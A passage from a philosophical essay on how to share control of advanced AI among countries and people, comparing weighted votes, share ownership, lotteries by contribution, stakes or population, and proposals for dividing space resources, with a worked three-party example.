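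Companies could buy equity, but only countries could vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and those shares dropped out of the count, the US would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the vote, just above the two-thirds majority the plan requires for major decisions such as releasing the model's weights. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree.

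Forethought gave the US a large share mainly to make the plan feasible, rather than because the US deserves it. The likely alternative is a project that the US dominates anyway. The other founders also have bargaining power, since they could threaten to withhold equipment that chipmakers need. Forethought admits that this choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

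Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI and people all over the world can buy their shares. In his illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while two other classes carry 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The company might restrict those two classes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Bostrom hopes that rivals who own part of the company will have less reason to race against it, and that powerful investors everywhere will want to protect its property rights because they share in them.

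Bostrom also argues that this would be less unequal than an American government project. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal control of a national project and nobody else had any, 4.2% of the world's people would have all the control, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, but votes could be much more concentrated than shares. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

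Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would each have very little influence, and asks which realistic alternative would give them more. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf. This is a fair reply to someone who wants the US to nationalise AI, but it doesn't show that richer people have a stronger claim to control AI.

None of these models uses a lottery. Shareholders divide profits, and voters make decisions together. With 52% of the votes, the US would win every ordinary decision in Forethought's project, but if those votes became chances in a draw, it would have a 48% chance of losing control. A pension fund with 1% of Bostrom's company would have hardly any influence over it, but in a draw it would have a 1% chance of controlling the AI outright. The founders would also lose their veto, because the winner of a draw wouldn't need anyone's consent.

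Small contributors might still prefer the draw because, as in Amar's lottery voting, each percentage point is worth the same.

### When odds are for sale

If every extra point is worth having, parties may compete to contribute more. Economists call a draw in which each side's chance equals its share of total spending a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Suppose control is worth *V* to each of *n* parties. If one of them spends *x* and the others spend *y* in total, its average gain is

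*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*

This is highest when (*x* + *y*)² = *Vy*. If all the parties reason this way and spend the same amount, *y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, so each spends

*x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*²

With two parties, each spends a quarter of what control is worth to it, so together they spend half of *V*. Three parties spend two thirds of *V* in total, and ten spend 90%. Yet their odds are the same as if each had spent one dollar.

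The money isn't necessarily wasted, because it pays for the AI. A race to contribute might even be welcome if only spending on safety tests earned a bigger chance, but rewarding spending on chips could push everyone to build a dangerous system sooner. The organisers could prevent the race by fixing the budget and each party's share in advance. A cap would also help, such as Intelsat's 40% or the 20% Bostrom suggests as a possible limit for any single country.

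The contest also favours the rich. With two parties, once neither can gain by changing what it spends, each one's chance equals the dollar value it places on control divided by the total value both place on it. Suppose both care equally about control, but the richer one minds losing a dollar only a tenth as much. It will then value control at ten times as many dollars, and its chance will be 91%.

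The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, according to figures that Bostrom cites, so if people bought tickets in proportion to their wealth, someone from that group would win nearly half the time. Some of that wealth may come from past wrongs. People who pay with stolen money don't gain a claim by it, at least not against their victims. In principle, we could credit the victims with the part of the payment that should have been theirs. If one country paid 60% of the cost and another paid 30%, but a third of the first country's money was taken from the second, the shares would become 40% and 50%. But nobody could agree on such figures for the real world, and if they could, it would be better to give the money back.

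The argument from desert has a problem even if nobody has stolen anything. A person born in a rich country who pays more has often given up no more than a poor person who pays less. If desert depends on the fraction of their income that people give, and everyone gives 1%, then everyone deserves the same and should get one ticket, however much more money the rich give.

Incentives and willingness to join are still reasons to give some parties better odds, but they are not claims in Broome's sense. If a country threatens to build its own AI unless it gets a bigger chance, the others might be wise to offer it one, even though they don't owe it one.

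### A say in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the decision could make to how well their life goes. People who live on a street, for example, have a greater stake in its speed limit than people across town who never use the street.

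If we treat stakes as a measure of claim strength, the principle gives the formula that combined Broome's rule with Kamm's. A group's chance is then its members' total stakes divided by everyone's total stakes.

However, having a lot at stake doesn't always give someone a claim to decide. In Robert Nozick's example, four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice may matter enormously to each of them, but she has the right to make it, and they have no right to vote on it. Nobody has a similar right to run an AI that will shape other people's lives, so the case for counting stakes is stronger here. But being affected may entitle people to protection more than to control. Patients have more at stake in an operation than the surgeon does, and they can refuse it, but they don't direct it.

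The principle also makes less difference when an AI affects everyone profoundly. If a decision could kill everybody, each person has a life at stake, so each gets one ticket. Few people would give a 20-year-old who may have 60 years to lose six times as many tickets as an 80-year-old who may have ten. It seems better to treat all very large stakes as equal, so that stakes change the odds only when some people have much less to lose than others.

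A harder problem is that people's stakes depend on what the winners would do. Suppose two groups of the same size share an AI that produces ten units of benefit. Group A would split the benefit equally if it won, while group B would keep everything. Winning gives A five units instead of none, and gives B ten instead of five. Both have the same amount at stake, so each gets a 50% chance, even though B has something at stake only because it wants to take A's half. If B decided to share, neither group would have anything at stake.

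We should therefore decide what a winner may do before we measure anyone's stakes. Limits on the winner can also help vulnerable people more than better odds would. Suppose each member of a poor group would lose three units if another group won, and these high stakes give the poor group a 75% chance of winning. Each member's expected loss is 0.75 units. If the other groups guaranteed the members an income that reduced the loss to one unit, the poor group's chance might fall to 50%, but the expected loss would be only 0.5 units.

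If the odds depend on reported stakes, groups also have an incentive to report the highest number that others will believe. One remedy is to give everyone the same number of points to spread over many decisions, so that exaggerating about one leaves fewer points for the rest. But if there is only a single draw for control, everyone would put all their points into it and have the same chance as if each had one ticket. Charging people for high reports would restore the advantage of the rich. Independent experts could assess the stakes instead, if they could overcome the difficulty of measuring claims. But a group might then raise its real stakes on purpose, for example by making its hospitals depend on the AI without any backup.

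### Claims on the galaxies

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a detailed plan for life with advanced AI. In its recommended scenario, Plan A, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) is delayed until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance discuss how to divide the resources beyond Earth that would then be within reach. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains that the team took this out of the main text because they worried that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put policymakers off.

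*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a forum post, describes the epilogue's proposal in order to criticise it. People would receive claims to resources in space and could later sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. The epilogue includes a plan to give 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. It also suggests possibly releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a thousand years and so on. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the forum announcement of the scenario, one reader describes the claims as tickets, each worth on average about a ten-billionth of everything we could ever reach. The proposal therefore starts from roughly one ticket each, with some of the resources perhaps going to people who contributed by behaving well.

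According to the critical post, a worry behind the supplement was that if people expected bargaining power to determine the division, they would spend the intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving, competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risks. This would be like the race to contribute, except that parties would race to build up power. Equal claims avoid this, because nobody can get a larger claim by racing.

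According to the post, selling claims brings the problem back. If people can use the wealth they had before AGI to buy galaxies afterwards, they have a strong reason to get rich first and to oppose any safety measure that might delay that purchase. The reward for altruism might not help much, since people could learn to look altruistic.

Sales could also make inequality permanent. The post argues that this inequality would affect lifespans as well as luxuries, because resources in space could keep minds running. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The post compares the proposal to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people received shares in state companies, mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. It suggests making each person's allocation inalienable, so that nobody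 could sell it, borrow against it or lease it out for thousands of years. We already treat organs and most pension rights similarly.

The post also suggests allocating only the space within 1,000 light years for now and leaving each further 1,000 light years to a later competition or civic process. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the first allocation would cover only a thousandth of the space within 10,000 light years. A mistake in the first round would therefore matter much less than if people divided everything at once.

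The comparison with Russia is imperfect because few people in the scenario would have to sell to pay their bills. As Alexander summarises it, a citizen's dividend reaches $1.6 million per person a year in 2035. The reader who called the claims tickets doubts that all the money on Earth could persuade more than a small minority to sell. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) also defends markets in the far future and argues that democracies could still redistribute wealth peacefully. If they could, a ban on sales would be less important. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* is less optimistic about redistribution, because countries that no longer depend on their citizens' work lose a major reason to look after them.

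All this assumes that somebody can enforce the claims. *On owning galaxies* dismisses the idea that property rights will survive and that people will exchange AI shares for galaxies. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes a suggestion from the supplement that every probe to another star might carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. People could divide the galaxies but would still need one set of rules for the nightwatchmen, so they would have to share control of those rules or draw lots for it. Whoever controlled the rules could decide what everyone's property was worth.

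The case against sales is stronger for tickets in a draw for control than for galaxies. Selling a galaxy doesn't affect the neighbours' galaxies, but members of a group pool their tickets, so a member who sells hers to a rival group lowers the chances of everyone else in her own. She might accept a price that is good for her but far too low to compensate them.

### Three parties and four rules

Suppose parties X, Y and Z share an AI. X has 10 million people and paid 60% of the cost, Y has 90 million and paid 30%, and Z has 100 million and paid 10%. Each person in X and Y has one unit at stake, while each person in Z has three, perhaps because Z has no other way to run its hospitals. To compare individuals, the last column shows each party's chance divided equally among its members.

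| Rule | X | Y | Z | Most against least influence per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket each (population) | 5% | 45% | 50% | Equal |
| Contribution | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60 to 1 |
| Stakes | 2.5% | 22.5% | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| Equal chance for each party | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 10 to 1 |
| Average of the four | 25.2% | 32.7% | 42.1% | 6.9 to 1 |

In most rows, every party would do better under some other rule, so that alone can't make a rejection reasonable in Scanlon's sense. People in Z have a further objection to contribution. They have three times as much at stake as people in X but a sixtieth of the influence, perhaps simply because they are poorer. Y and Z can both reject equal chances for parties, because the border around X's 10 million people is no reason to count each of them nine or ten times.

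X's objection to one ticket each, that its people paid 60% of the cost and get 5% of the chances, is really an objection to how much they paid. Parfit suggests that the five pay David's share of the rescue service. Y and Z could likewise repay X until it had paid only 5% of the cost, and if they can't afford this now, X could recover the money from the AI's profits. Money can make up for X's overpayment, but it's much harder to see how it could make up for giving 100 million people so little chance of control.

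The stakes rule halves the chances that X and Y would have with one ticket each. Whether they can reasonably reject the rule depends on why Z's people have more at stake. If a guarantee of hospital care would reduce Z's stakes to one unit per person, X and Y can offer the guarantee and ask for one ticket each. If they refuse to pay for it, they have weak grounds to complain about Z's better odds.

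One ticket each would also win if the parties voted on the rules and each had one vote. Y prefers it to every other rule, X also prefers it to the stakes rule, and Z also prefers it to the rest. If people voted individually for whichever rule gave their party the better chance, it would tie with the stakes rule at 100 million votes each and beat every other rule by 190 million to 10 million.

Averaging the rules avoids the worst result for each party. X gets 25% instead of 2.5%, and Z gets 42% instead of 10%. This may appeal to someone who can't decide which rule is right. But if Z has a good objection to odds based on contribution, it also has an objection to giving them a quarter of the weight. The parties would also fight over the weights, because moving ten percentage points of weight from population to contribution would raise X's chance by 5.5 points and lower Z's by four. X could also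 split into two parties, which would raise its combined chance under the average from 25% to 29%.

The parties could also use different rules for different matters instead of averaging them. After 1973, Intelsat gave each country one vote in its assembly, weighted votes by use in a separate meeting, and based seats on its daily management board on shares. X, Y and Z could use contributions to decide who gets the first profits, stakes to decide who gets the strongest guarantees, and a draw with one ticket per person to decide who gets control.

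X might still refuse, because a 5% chance and a refund would not tempt it if it could build its own AI and be sure of controlling it. To prevent a dangerous race, Y and Z might then offer X a 25% chance, much as Forethought would offer the US most of the votes. That could be a sensible way to secure X's cooperation, but X could not say that it was owed the extra 20 percentage points.
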